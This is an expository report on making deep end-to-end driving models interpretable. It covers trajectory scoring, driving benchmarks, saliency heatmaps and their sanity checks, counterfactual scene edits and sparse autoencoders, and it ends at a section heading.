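# Making deep driving models transparent: from black-box to grey-box and white-box designs

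## What makes a driving model a black, grey or white box

An automated car must convert sensor data into movement many times a second. Engineers once wrote most of this conversion by hand as rules and equations, but deep neural networks now do much of it. A deep neural network is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. In many current systems, such a network determines the car's path, and engineers may not be able to tell why the car braked even though they can read every weight.

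Engineers call a model like that a black box. In a white box, a person can read and check the whole path from input to decision. A grey box has some readable parts and some opaque learned ones. Safety assessors, courts and drivers have reasons to want grey or white boxes, but some engineers suspect that these models drive less well. The literature uses the terms in two senses, which are easier to distinguish with a concrete driving system as an example.

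### The pipeline and the single network

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a two-lane carriageway, 40 m behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s. A conventional automated car handles this in stages. Perception turns camera images, and often laser range measurements (lidar), into a list of objects: one vehicle, 40 m ahead, 15 m/s. Prediction estimates where each object will go, so in four seconds the vehicle will probably be 60 m further on. The planner then chooses a trajectory, a sequence of positions for the next few seconds, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, uses nearly the same division but counts prediction as part of planning.

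An engineer can inspect every hand-over in this modular pipeline. If the car fails to brake, the object list shows whether perception missed the vehicle or the planner failed to respond to it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, credit the pipeline with this ease of debugging but also describe its drawbacks. Each module has its own training target, which may have little to do with good driving. For example, training rewards a detector equally for finding a parked car across the road and the vehicle ahead. Errors also add up from stage to stage. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that the hand-overs also lose information. For example, if the object list records only a box and a speed for each vehicle, it leaves out the brake lights.

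The end-to-end model is the response to these complaints. Chen and colleagues define it as a fully differentiable program that takes raw sensor data and outputs a plan or control commands. "Differentiable" means the training procedure can trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and adjust all the weights together. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small 1988 network that computed steering from camera and laser range finder data. Nvidia revived the idea in 2016 with a much larger network trained on human driving.

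Most current end-to-end models differ from those two. UniAD, an influential 2023 design, combines detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning in one system trained with planning as the goal. Guan and colleagues therefore argue that a model should count as "end-to-end" if its learned parts are coupled around the final driving behaviour, whether or not it has internal structure. So an end-to-end model need not be a featureless black box. But its parts pass each other feature vectors, which are long rows of unnamed numbers, whereas the planner in the old pipeline receives only the object list. An end-to-end network can therefore output an accurate map of the road while its plan depends on something in the features that the map leaves out.

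### Choosing a trajectory by scoring

Early end-to-end models output a steering angle. Later ones mostly output trajectories, which other software can check for collisions or for leaving the road. A common way to produce a trajectory is trajectory scoring, in which the model generates many candidates, scores each one and drives the best. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that uses only this method, which makes it a good example to walk through.

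The model first uses an image network with 21.8 million weights to turn images from three forward-facing cameras into feature vectors. A second, smaller encoder does the same for the car's own state.

The planner's candidate trajectories are prepared before the car sets off. Sun and colleagues split each recorded human trajectory into a path (its shape on the ground) and a velocity profile (the speed at each half-second over four seconds). They clustered these into 1,024 typical paths and 256 typical profiles. Every path can be combined with every profile, so the planner has 262,144 trajectories to choose from.

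Scoring all of them in detail would take too long. The network first scores paths and profiles separately, and keeps 20 of each. It then combines the survivors into 400 trajectories and compares each one with the scene features. For every trajectory it predicts several sub-scores, for properties such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress, and a fixed formula merges them into one number. The last step is

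$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}} s(\tau, o_t)$$

where $\tau$ is a candidate from the set $\mathcal{T}$, $o_t$ is the sensor data at time $t$, and $s$ is the learned score. The car drives $\tau^*$, the candidate with the highest score.

The sub-scores get their meaning from training, when a rule-based program marks the candidates in recorded scenes, for example as hitting the van or mounting the kerb. The network learns to predict those marks, and also to score candidates higher the closer they are to what the human driver did. The program can't run on the road, because it needs a labelled scene and the other vehicles' future movements. The sub-scores there are the network's predictions of the marks, made from pixels. They have familiar names, but the computation behind each one is as opaque as the rest of the network.

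Other planners differ in how many candidates they score and where those candidates come from. *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia and Fudan University, presents GTRS, which scores 8,192 fixed candidates together with 100 new ones. A diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step, generates the new ones for the current scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) generates only 64 candidates and predicts six sub-scores for each. Because generating and scoring are separate, engineers can retrain the scorer while the generator stays frozen, as *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) does. The rejected candidates and their scores also remain available afterwards, so anyone trying to understand the decision can ask why braking scored higher than carrying on, which is a more specific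 question than why the car braked.

### How researchers test a planner

An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with recorded driving, and the plan never affects the scene. It takes few resources and uses real sensor data, but its results can be badly misleading. Chen and colleagues describe a car merging into a turning lane, where merging now and merging a little later may both be fine, but the test penalises whichever one the human driver did not choose. A more serious problem is that high scores may require little perception. Dauner and colleagues (2024) note in *NAVSIM* that about 75% of the scenarios in nuScenes, a widely used dataset, consist of trivial straight driving, and that a network which received only the car's own motion, with no camera input, matched the lowest published errors on that dataset.

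In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so its errors affect what it sees next. If the car drifts half a metre, the model must cope with a view that its training data may contain few examples of. Guan and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results to this, since open-loop tests only show the model views from where the human driver was.

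Five resources come up again and again in the literature.

**nuPlan** is a closed-loop benchmark built on recorded traffic. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues proposed it in *nuPlan* (2021) because they thought distance to the recorded path was an unfair measure of long-term planning. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,282 hours of driving from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A run lasts 15 seconds at ten steps a second, according to *CarPlanner* (2025), and the other vehicles either replay their recordings or follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a car-following formula. Planners receive maps and lists of objects, so nuPlan tests planning without perception.

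**NAVSIM** sits between open and closed loop. The planner receives real sensor data once and commits to a four-second trajectory, which a simulator then carries out while the other vehicles replay their recordings. The result is the Predictive Driver Model score, or PDM score:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

Each term runs from 0 to 1. NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (staying on the drivable area) multiply everything else, so hitting a pedestrian brings the score to zero even if the ride is smooth. EP is progress along the route compared with a safe upper bound, and C is comfort. TTC drops to 0 if the time to collision, projected at constant speed and heading, ever falls below a threshold. After Dauner and colleagues removed the easy scenes, a car that only held its speed and heading scored 22%, while human drivers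 scored 95%.

Learned planners have nearly closed that gap. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports 94.6 for its best model, above the 89.1 of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner the score is named after. But the traffic never reacts to the planner, and *S2Planner* (2026) rightly warns against reading the score as a measure of long-run driving. NAVSIM's second version adds terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and other aspects of driving. It also adds a second stage, which *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains. The planner must continue from synthetic views, and the views closest to where its first plan ended count most. On a hard selection of such scenes, the winning GTRS entry, an ensemble of six models, scored 49.4.

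**CARLA** is an open-source simulator that allows full closed-loop driving from camera images, though its computer-drawn streets are not fully realistic. **Bench2Drive** runs inside it, with 220 routes covering 44 types of scenario, and reports a driving score and a success rate. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) explains that a route counts as a success only if the car finishes it with no infraction other than driving too slowly. The routes are only about 150 m long and lie in towns that the models have seen in training, so *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) treats Bench2Drive as a training benchmark. Sun and colleagues' planner succeeds on 70% of the routes.

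*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes the **Waymo end-to-end dataset**, which contains 4,021 segments (about 12 hours) of situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time. The test is open-loop, but it measures agreement with trajectories that human raters preferred, so a sensible plan can score well even if it differs from what the recorded driver did.

All of these measure only driving, so a model could rank first on every one and still be unreadable. Making it readable would not by itself change its scores.

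### Two meanings of the same colours

In the older engineering usage, a white-box model comes from theory, a black-box model from fitting to data, and a grey-box model from both. As machine learning spread, a second usage developed alongside the first, in which the colour describes whether a person can follow the model. In *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models*, Boos, Mälzer and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the single scale with a map that has two axes, one for how far theory or data shapes the model and one for its complexity. They name the map's four corners.

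| Example | Source of knowledge | Can a person follow it? | Name on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooke's law for a spring | theory | yes | true white box |
| Finite element simulation | theory | hardly | human-grey |
| Decision tree | data | yes | data-grey |
| Deep neural network | data | no | true black box |

The two usages conflict in the middle rows. A finite element crash simulation divides the car body into a very large number of small pieces and solves textbook mechanics for all of them. It is white by source of knowledge, yet nobody can trace by hand why one door pillar buckled and the other held. A decision tree fitted to driving logs is the reverse case. It contains no theory, only thresholds that an algorithm found in data, so it is black by source. But a driver could read its rules aloud, such as "if the gap is under 45 m and the closing speed is above 3 m/s, brake."

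The map is useful, but Boos and colleagues tie interpretability to the theory-or-data axis as well as to complexity, which blurs the two axes again. The distinction works best if interpretability is tied to complexity alone. Size also matters more than the examples suggest. A decision tree with eight leaves is readable, but the same algorithm can produce one with eighty thousand leaves, which is not. Kuznietsov and colleagues make the corresponding point about driving software, where a system built entirely from white-box parts can be too large to trace.

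From here on, black, grey and white describe how much of a model a person can follow, except where the report discusses combining physical equations with neural networks. Researchers in that area use "grey-box" to mean a mixture of theory and data, and the term keeps that meaning there. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) similarly separate data-driven from theory-informed models of drivers in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*. A theory-informed model is not necessarily one a person can follow.

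By this usage, a network that turns images directly into steering is a black box. A trajectory scorer with named sub-scores is dark grey, since anyone can check the final formula but not the numbers that go into it. The formula of the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes an acceleration from the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and a desired distance, is white under both definitions. In a real car, however, a perception network would supply the gap and the speeds, so the vehicle as a whole would be grey.

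### Why does the car brake?

In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a vehicle doing 15 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so at constant speeds the two would collide after 8 seconds. A trajectory-scoring planner considers three candidate trajectories over the next four seconds and combines the sub-scores for each with the PDM formula. The scores below are invented for illustration.

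| Candidate | Gap to the vehicle after 4 s | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep lane and speed | 20 m | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| B: brake evenly to 15 m/s | 30 m | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.00 | **0.93** |
| C: move to the left lane at 20 m/s | 20 m, one lane over | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The planner picks B and the car brakes. The table partly explains why. A loses to B because its time-to-collision sub-score is only 0.60. If that sub-score were above about 0.88 and nothing else changed, the arithmetic would put A ahead and the car would keep its speed.

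It is also not very deep, because it doesn't explain where the 0.60 came from. The geometry alone does not determine that score. Under candidate A the time to collision falls from 8 seconds to 4, so a rule with a threshold of 3 seconds would give a full score and one with a threshold of 5 seconds would give zero. The network computed 0.60 from pixels. It may have used the closing speed, but it may equally have responded to glowing brake lights, the size of the vehicle in the image, or some feature of the road that was correlated with braking in the training data. Relying on any of these would lead the car to brake here but to make mistakes in other situations.

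Zablocki and colleagues (2021) organise their survey, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, around two broad ways to learn more about how a driving model makes decisions. Post hoc methods take a trained model as it is and compute explanations of its decisions afterwards. They leave the driving unchanged but may misdescribe it. A readable design changes the model itself so that its decisions have to pass through steps a person can inspect. This lowers the risk of misdescription, provided that the decisions really do depend on those steps and don't bypass them.

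A false explanation of a driving model's decision can be hard to notice because it sounds reasonable. Any passenger would say "The car brakes because it is catching up with a slower vehicle", whether or not the model braked for that reason. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. Their example is a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which produces convincing sentences that may have no connection with the model's decision. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that plausibility also outweighs faithfulness in large language models, whose training favours explanations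 that read well. Some driving systems now include such models.

The passenger's sentence may also be a good justification without being an explanation. Kuznietsov and colleagues distinguish the two, treating a decision as justifiable if someone can show that it was good, whatever computation produced it. Braking behind a slower vehicle is easy to justify, but an engineer can't use that justification to predict what the car will do behind a slower vehicle whose brake lights are broken.

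A better check is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input or an internal value to see whether the decision changes. For example, a tester could set the speed of the vehicle ahead to 20 m/s and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. If closing speed was the reason for braking, candidate A should now score higher and the car should hold its speed. If the planner still brakes, the passenger's explanation is at best incomplete. A positive result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the edited recording may also differ from the original in unintended ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem even for language models, because researchers can assess it only through proxies, and different proxies can give different results for the same explanation.

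## Explaining a trained model by its inputs: heatmaps and altered scenes

In the braking example, candidate A lost because its time-to-collision sub-score, which the network computed from pixels, was only 0.60. An engineer can use attribution to look for the parts of the image that led to this score, without changing the network. Attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to an output. These numbers form a heatmap, also called a saliency map, when they are laid over the camera image as colours. Some attribution methods calculate how the output would respond to a tiny change in the input, while others remove part of the input and measure how much the output changes.

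### Gradients

Let $S(x)$ be one output of the network for the input $x$, here A's sub-score for the three camera images. Gradient attribution is the derivative of that output with respect to every input value:

$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The method assigns each pixel the rate at which the sub-score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

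The gradient only describes tiny changes, however. If the vehicle ahead is plainly visible, making it a shade paler may leave the score where it was, even though removing it would change the score a lot. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe several refinements. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $b$, for example a black one, and adds up the gradients while the real image fades in:

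$$E_k = (x_k - b_k) \int_0^1 g_k\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\, dt$$

Here $g_k$ is the gradient for pixel value $k$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The attributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the two images. Grad-CAM uses the coarse grid of features from the last image-processing layer and weights each feature by its gradient. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as gradients pass back through the network, which gives crisp pictures.

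### Occlusion

Occlusion takes away one object or patch $i$ and reruns the network. The attribution is the output with the object minus the output without it:

$$A_i = S(x) - S(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the output is a whole trajectory, we measure the distance between the two trajectories instead of subtracting. In the example, a useful output is B's lead over A, because that lead makes the car brake. Suppose an engineer first paints out the vehicle ahead, then restores it and paints out a roadside billboard. The numbers are again invented.

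| Scene | Total for A (keep speed) | Total for B (brake) | B's lead | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.11 | |
| Vehicle removed | 0.99 | 0.94 | −0.05 | 0.16 |
| Billboard removed | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Without the vehicle, the planner picks A and the car holds its speed. It travels 80 m in four seconds instead of 70 m, so the trajectory ends 10 m farther along. Without the billboard, the planner still picks B and the trajectory doesn't change. An engineer who compared only trajectories would miss that the billboard contributes to the braking. The billboard could change the decision if the choice between A and B were closer.

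Occlusion has two weaknesses. First, the removed region has to be filled with something, and the output may change because of the filler. A grey rectangle on a motorway, for example, is an object that was never in the network's training data. Second, removing one object at a time hides causes that are each sufficient on their own. If two slow vehicles were driving one close behind the other, removing either would leave a reason to brake, so both might receive an attribution near zero.

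### Attention maps

Some networks produce a heatmap as part of their own computation. An attention layer gives each position $i$ in the image grid a weight

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_j \exp(e_j)}$$

where $e_i$ is a learned relevance score, and multiplies the features at that position by the weight. The weights sum to 1, so it is tempting to read them as shares of the decision.

A region highlighted in an attention heatmap may not have influenced the model's output, because a later layer may ignore what it receives. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) explains that an attention layer has to pass on everything that might matter. The paper's steering network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers then had to determine whether a sign was there.

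Kim and Canny therefore filtered the attention map by grouping the attention into blobs, blanking out each blob in the input image and measuring whether the steering prediction got worse. On two of their datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning they had no real effect on steering. Maps can also leave out important cues, as in some scenes in *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which describes a driving network with very sparse attention. In these scenes, either the network ignored the cue or the map failed to show that the network used it.

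Nvidia developed an early method for explaining the steering network it introduced in 2016, later named PilotNet. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) describes the method, which highlights the image regions that mattered most for the steering angle and is fast enough to run on the test car's computer. According to *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019), the work concluded that PilotNet's features resemble the ones that matter to a human driver. This makes the heatmaps plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not necessarily faithful.

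### Heatmaps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo and colleagues devised a test of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. They replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the heatmap at each step. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that explained the trained network's decisions should have changed completely.

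Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test, in which Adebayo and colleagues randomised a trained network's layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After several blocks of layers had been randomised, its map for a photograph of a bird still showed the outline, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape explained the answer.

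The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and involves no training. A heatmap that only traced edges could be especially misleading in driving, because the strongest edges in a road scene are often lane markings, kerbs and vehicle outlines, which is where people expect a good driving network to look.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the test, finding that its results depend on the images used and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks built so that one known object determines the answer. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to object detectors, which are closer to driving. Failing on the images of interest is a good reason to reject a method for those images, but passing shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map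 can still mislead.

### Can a heatmap warn of a bad plan?

If heatmaps do capture what a planner relies on, they might reveal when it is about to make a mistake. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested this on three published end-to-end planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD. They cut the six camera images into small patches and searched for a set $R$ of patches that scored highly on

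$$F(R) = -\lambda_1 \lVert \hat{y}(R) - \hat{y} \rVert + \lambda_2 \lVert \hat{y}(V \setminus R) - \hat{y} \rVert$$

where $V$ is the set of all patches, $\hat{y}$ is the original trajectory and the $\lambda$s are weights. The first term is best when the chosen patches alone reproduce the trajectory, and the second when removing them changes it. Because the search removes patches in groups, it can catch some of the backup causes that single removals miss.

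From each heatmap they computed three numbers, which measure how concentrated the attribution is overall, within each camera image, and across the six cameras. They suspected that a plan based on one small region would be fragile. On the nuScenes validation scenes, the three numbers together had a weak rank correlation with the plan's distance from the human driver's path, about 0.30 where 1 would be perfect agreement. The numbers were better at predicting collisions. Given one colliding plan and one safe plan, the risk score ranked the colliding one higher about 77% of the time, against 50% for guessing and 55% to 64% for simple facts about the scene, such as the number of visible objects.

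The result also held on scenes left out of the fitting. When Yang and colleagues flagged the tenth of those plans with the highest risk scores, they caught 40% to 42% of the worst tenth, so most of the flags were false alarms. The method is far too slow to use in a moving car, because one sample took about 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner. It might help engineers choose which recordings to review, but the tests were open-loop, and a high risk score doesn't explain what went wrong.

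### Training a network to give better heatmaps

Other researchers change the network itself, training it to produce better heatmaps. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) starts from TCP, a driving network with a single front camera. Such a network computes many feature maps, each a grid of responses to some pattern in the image, and several may respond to the same spot. The new training term takes the strongest response of any map at each position, adds these up and rewards a larger sum. Because each map's total response is limited, the sum grows when different maps peak in different places.

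On one set of CARLA routes, the driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9. Red-light infractions and collisions with fixed objects each fell from 0.04 to 0.01 per kilometre, and collisions with vehicles fell from 0.09 to 0.07. Stop-sign infractions rose from 0.09 to 0.14. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to the old network's slow, hesitant driving, which more often met the simulator's stopping rule by accident. Many of the stop signs were also words painted on the road and were visible only briefly.

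The driving gains are substantial, but the evidence that the network became more interpretable is weaker. The new heatmaps covered 27% to 33% of the area of pedestrians, vehicles, traffic lights and similar objects, up from 6% to 9%, but the share of the highlighted area that lay on such objects stayed at about 1% to 2%. Highlighting more of the image could produce both results. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also argue that better interpretability goes with fewer infractions, but the same training term changed both, so the comparison can't show that one led to the other.

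Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, combine a heatmap with written reasons. Their network passes one dashboard image through attention layers to two outputs. The first gives probabilities for four actions: move forward, stop or slow down, turn left and turn right. The second uses the image features and those probabilities to pick from 21 fixed reasons, such as "traffic light is green". Grad-CAM then produces a heatmap.

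The network computes the reason after the action, so the reason cannot have caused the action. For one image, it output the correct action, a right turn, but gave "no lane on the right" as a reason. The heatmap combines the gradients of the action and the reason in equal parts, so a bright region may have influenced the action or only the reason.

Hosseini Azad and colleagues scored the reasons against human labels on the BDD-OIA dataset and found an F1 score of 0.551, the best of the models compared. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels found. Their joint score, which counts an action and a reason only when both are right, was 0.487. They interpret this as the right decision for the right reason in 48.73% of cases, but an F1 score is not a share of cases. Agreement with a human label also doesn't show that the network used the same reason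 as the human.

### Altered scenes

A counterfactual scene is a copy of a real input scene with something changed. A crude way to make one is to cover part of the scene with a grey box, but the network may react to the box itself. Image generators can now fill that area with plausible road instead, which makes such a reaction less likely.

Researchers using generated images either choose a change themselves and measure its effect, or have a program search for a small, realistic change that reverses the decision, as STEEX (2022) and OCTET (2023) do for driving images. In the braking example, such a search might return the same picture with the brake lights switched off, which would show that the network was relying on the lights. The search can find several such changes for the same scene, though, and finding one doesn't rule out the others.

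Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, made the changes themselves. They took 210 busy nuScenes scenes, found the objects in the front-camera image with a detector, and used an image generator to paint out one object at a time. This gave 3,062 pairs of original and altered images. They ran each through Alpamayo 1, Nvidia's vision-language-action model, which takes images and text and produces both language and a trajectory. The model generates several trajectories partly at random, so they compared the average trajectory before and after the edit:

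$$AD = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{edited}} - \bar{p}_t^{\,\text{original}} \rVert$$

Here $\bar{p}_t$ is the average planned position at step $t$, so AD is the mean shift of the plan in metres.

Some of the averages look sensible, although in one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Removing a bus moved the plan by 0.66 m on average, a truck by 0.51 m, a traffic light by 0.48 m, a person by 0.46 m and a car by 0.35 m. Red lights had a larger effect than green ones (0.76 m against 0.23 m), but software could determine the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.

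The results for individual objects are much less reliable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, only 5.7% of objects kept their exact rank within a scene, and 39.7% of those in the top three stayed there. An investigator asking which object caused a particular plan could therefore get a different answer from each run. A natural baseline for judging an object's effect is how far the plan moves between two runs on the same unedited image, and the unstable ranks suggest that this distance is not small.

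Removing an object brought the model's best trajectory closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model processes the scene as a whole, but one would also expect roughly this figure if the shifts were unrelated to accuracy. The model's input was also unusual, because they blanked every camera except the front one and supplied a single still image, so the model could not detect other vehicles' motion.

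Image edits have uses beyond explaining a single plan. Panda and colleagues also used their pairs to look for changes inside the network. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object mentioned in a model's written reasoning.

### Which objects should matter?

Even a perfect measure of influence would not tell an engineer whether the influence was legitimate. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside standard for judging this. It audits SparseDrive, an earlier relative of the planner described above, which keeps a separate row of internal values for each detected vehicle or pedestrian. It sets one object's row to zero and reruns only the planning part, which avoids the problems of a painted image. Separately, it uses each object's position, speed and type to estimate whether the object could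 physically affect the car.

On 81 nuScenes frames, removing a relevant object changed the plan by a relative 0.046 on average, and removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005. The planner relied about nine times as much on relevant objects. But removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one. Guo and colleagues describe this as spurious reliance that is occasionally severe. However, this compares a maximum with an average, and with about 50 objects per frame, the largest of many small effects will stand out even if most are harmless.

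An artificial test gives stronger evidence for the outside standard. Guo and colleagues programmed a simple planner to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards, then built scenes around it. Flagging the most influential objects was right only 34% of the time, because real hazards are influential too. Adding the physical estimate raised this to 95%. The standard still depends on the quality of its geometry, and it occasionally wrongly flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in.

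### Baidu's "white" box

Most of these tests examine only the plan. In the Baidu study *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) let the car drive on in the CARLA simulator, so that a missing input could lead to a crash. They built a planner that receives bird's-eye-view features, a grid of features seen from above, which a network computes from camera and lidar data. The planner gets its other inputs directly from the simulator, including the route, speed, obstacles and traffic lights. The researchers set one input at a time to zero.

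| Input set to zero | Driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| Detailed route | 20.6 |
| Next target point | 32.6 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.7 |
| Current speed | 88.6 |
| Past speeds | 93.9 |
| Map | 94.6 |
| Obstacles | 94.9 |
| Stop signs | 94.9 |
| Turn command | 96.6 |

They also edited inputs during the drive. When they changed a green light to red, the car braked before the stop line. When they fixed the speed input at 10 m/s, it accelerated but still avoided obstacles. Changing the route or the target point alone barely redirected the car, but changing both could send it the wrong way down a road. Gradients were consistent with these results. The plan was more sensitive to traffic lights at junctions and to obstacles when one was ahead.

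These results are useful for debugging, and closed-loop testing makes them stronger evidence than a heatmap. But the table is easy to misread because it covers only eleven of the 1,024 ways to include or omit the ten inputs. Li and colleagues at Baidu conclude that the map, command, stop signs and obstacles are insignificant for the final plan. The obstacle list may well be redundant, because the bird's-eye-view features also contain the obstacles, but the car would still be dangerous if both were removed.

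The paper goes further and describes its work as the first to turn the black box of end-to-end driving "into a white one". It does not meet this report's definition of a white box, because the study tests only how inputs affect decisions, not the steps in between. The experiments show that a red light makes the car brake, but not at what distance it starts braking, or whether it would brake for a red light meant for another lane. Two planners could produce the same table of results and differ in both respects. One of the most important inputs, the bird's-eye-view features, is the output of another deep network, and its individual values have no names. An engineer would still have to run the car at an unfamiliar junction to find out what it will do there.

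## Finding readable features inside the network

The Baidu experiments changed a planner's inputs and measured its outputs. An engineer can also inspect the steps in between by printing every number that one layer of the network passes to the next. In the braking example, these numbers might show whether the planner had computed a closing speed or was responding to brake lights. But the numbers have no labels, and a single one often has several meanings.

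Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to read these internal numbers and trace how later parts of the network use them. One of its most popular tools, the sparse autoencoder, comes from research on language models. Three studies from the second half of 2026 apply this tool to systems that plan a car's path from camera images.

### Why one neuron has several meanings

Each layer produces an activation, which is a vector with one number per neuron. Activations are hard to read because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Only some respond to a single thing, as a neuron for red lights or cyclists would. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and pieces of computer code.

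The usual explanation is superposition. A network may need to represent far more properties, or features, than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across all the neurons. Two neurons can hold only two directions at right angles, but they can hold more if the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that have to store five features in two dimensions. Overlapping directions work well when the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

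By this reasoning, rare features are the most likely to share neurons, while *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But some of the most safety-critical sights in driving, such as a child running out between parked cars, are also rare.

Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, and that methods based on the idea can find readable features even where there is no superposition.

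### Separating the features

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of a trained network, whose own weights stay frozen. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, use a version that turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

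$$z = \text{ReLU}(\text{TopK}(Wx)), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

The matrix $W$ has one row per feature, so $Wx$ measures how far the activation $x$ points in each feature's direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. Each column of the dictionary $D$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts $W$ and $D$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Nobody specifies the features in advance. Because the autoencoder may use only $k$ features at a time, it reconstructs activations best when its features are patterns that recur across many inputs.

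Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three features: "vehicle ahead" with direction (1, 0), "red light" with (−0.5, 0.87) and "cyclist" with (−0.5, −0.87). Each row of $W$ equals the matching direction, and $k$ is 1.

| Scene | Activation $x$ | $Wx$ | Features $z$ | Rebuilt $\hat{x}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (strength 2) | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Red light (2) | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
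| Cyclist (2) | (−1, −1.73) | (−1, −1, 2) | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) |
| Vehicle (2) and red light (1) | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, −1.5) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The first neuron outputs −1 for both a red light and a cyclist, so that neuron alone can't distinguish them, but the features can. In the last scene, the overlap between the red light's direction and the vehicle's direction cancels the red light's reading exactly, and $z$ contains only the vehicle. Allowing two active features wouldn't help, because the red light's reading is zero. The rebuilt activation still accounts for 75% of the original's squared length, even though it has lost the red light.

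### How much of the driving survives

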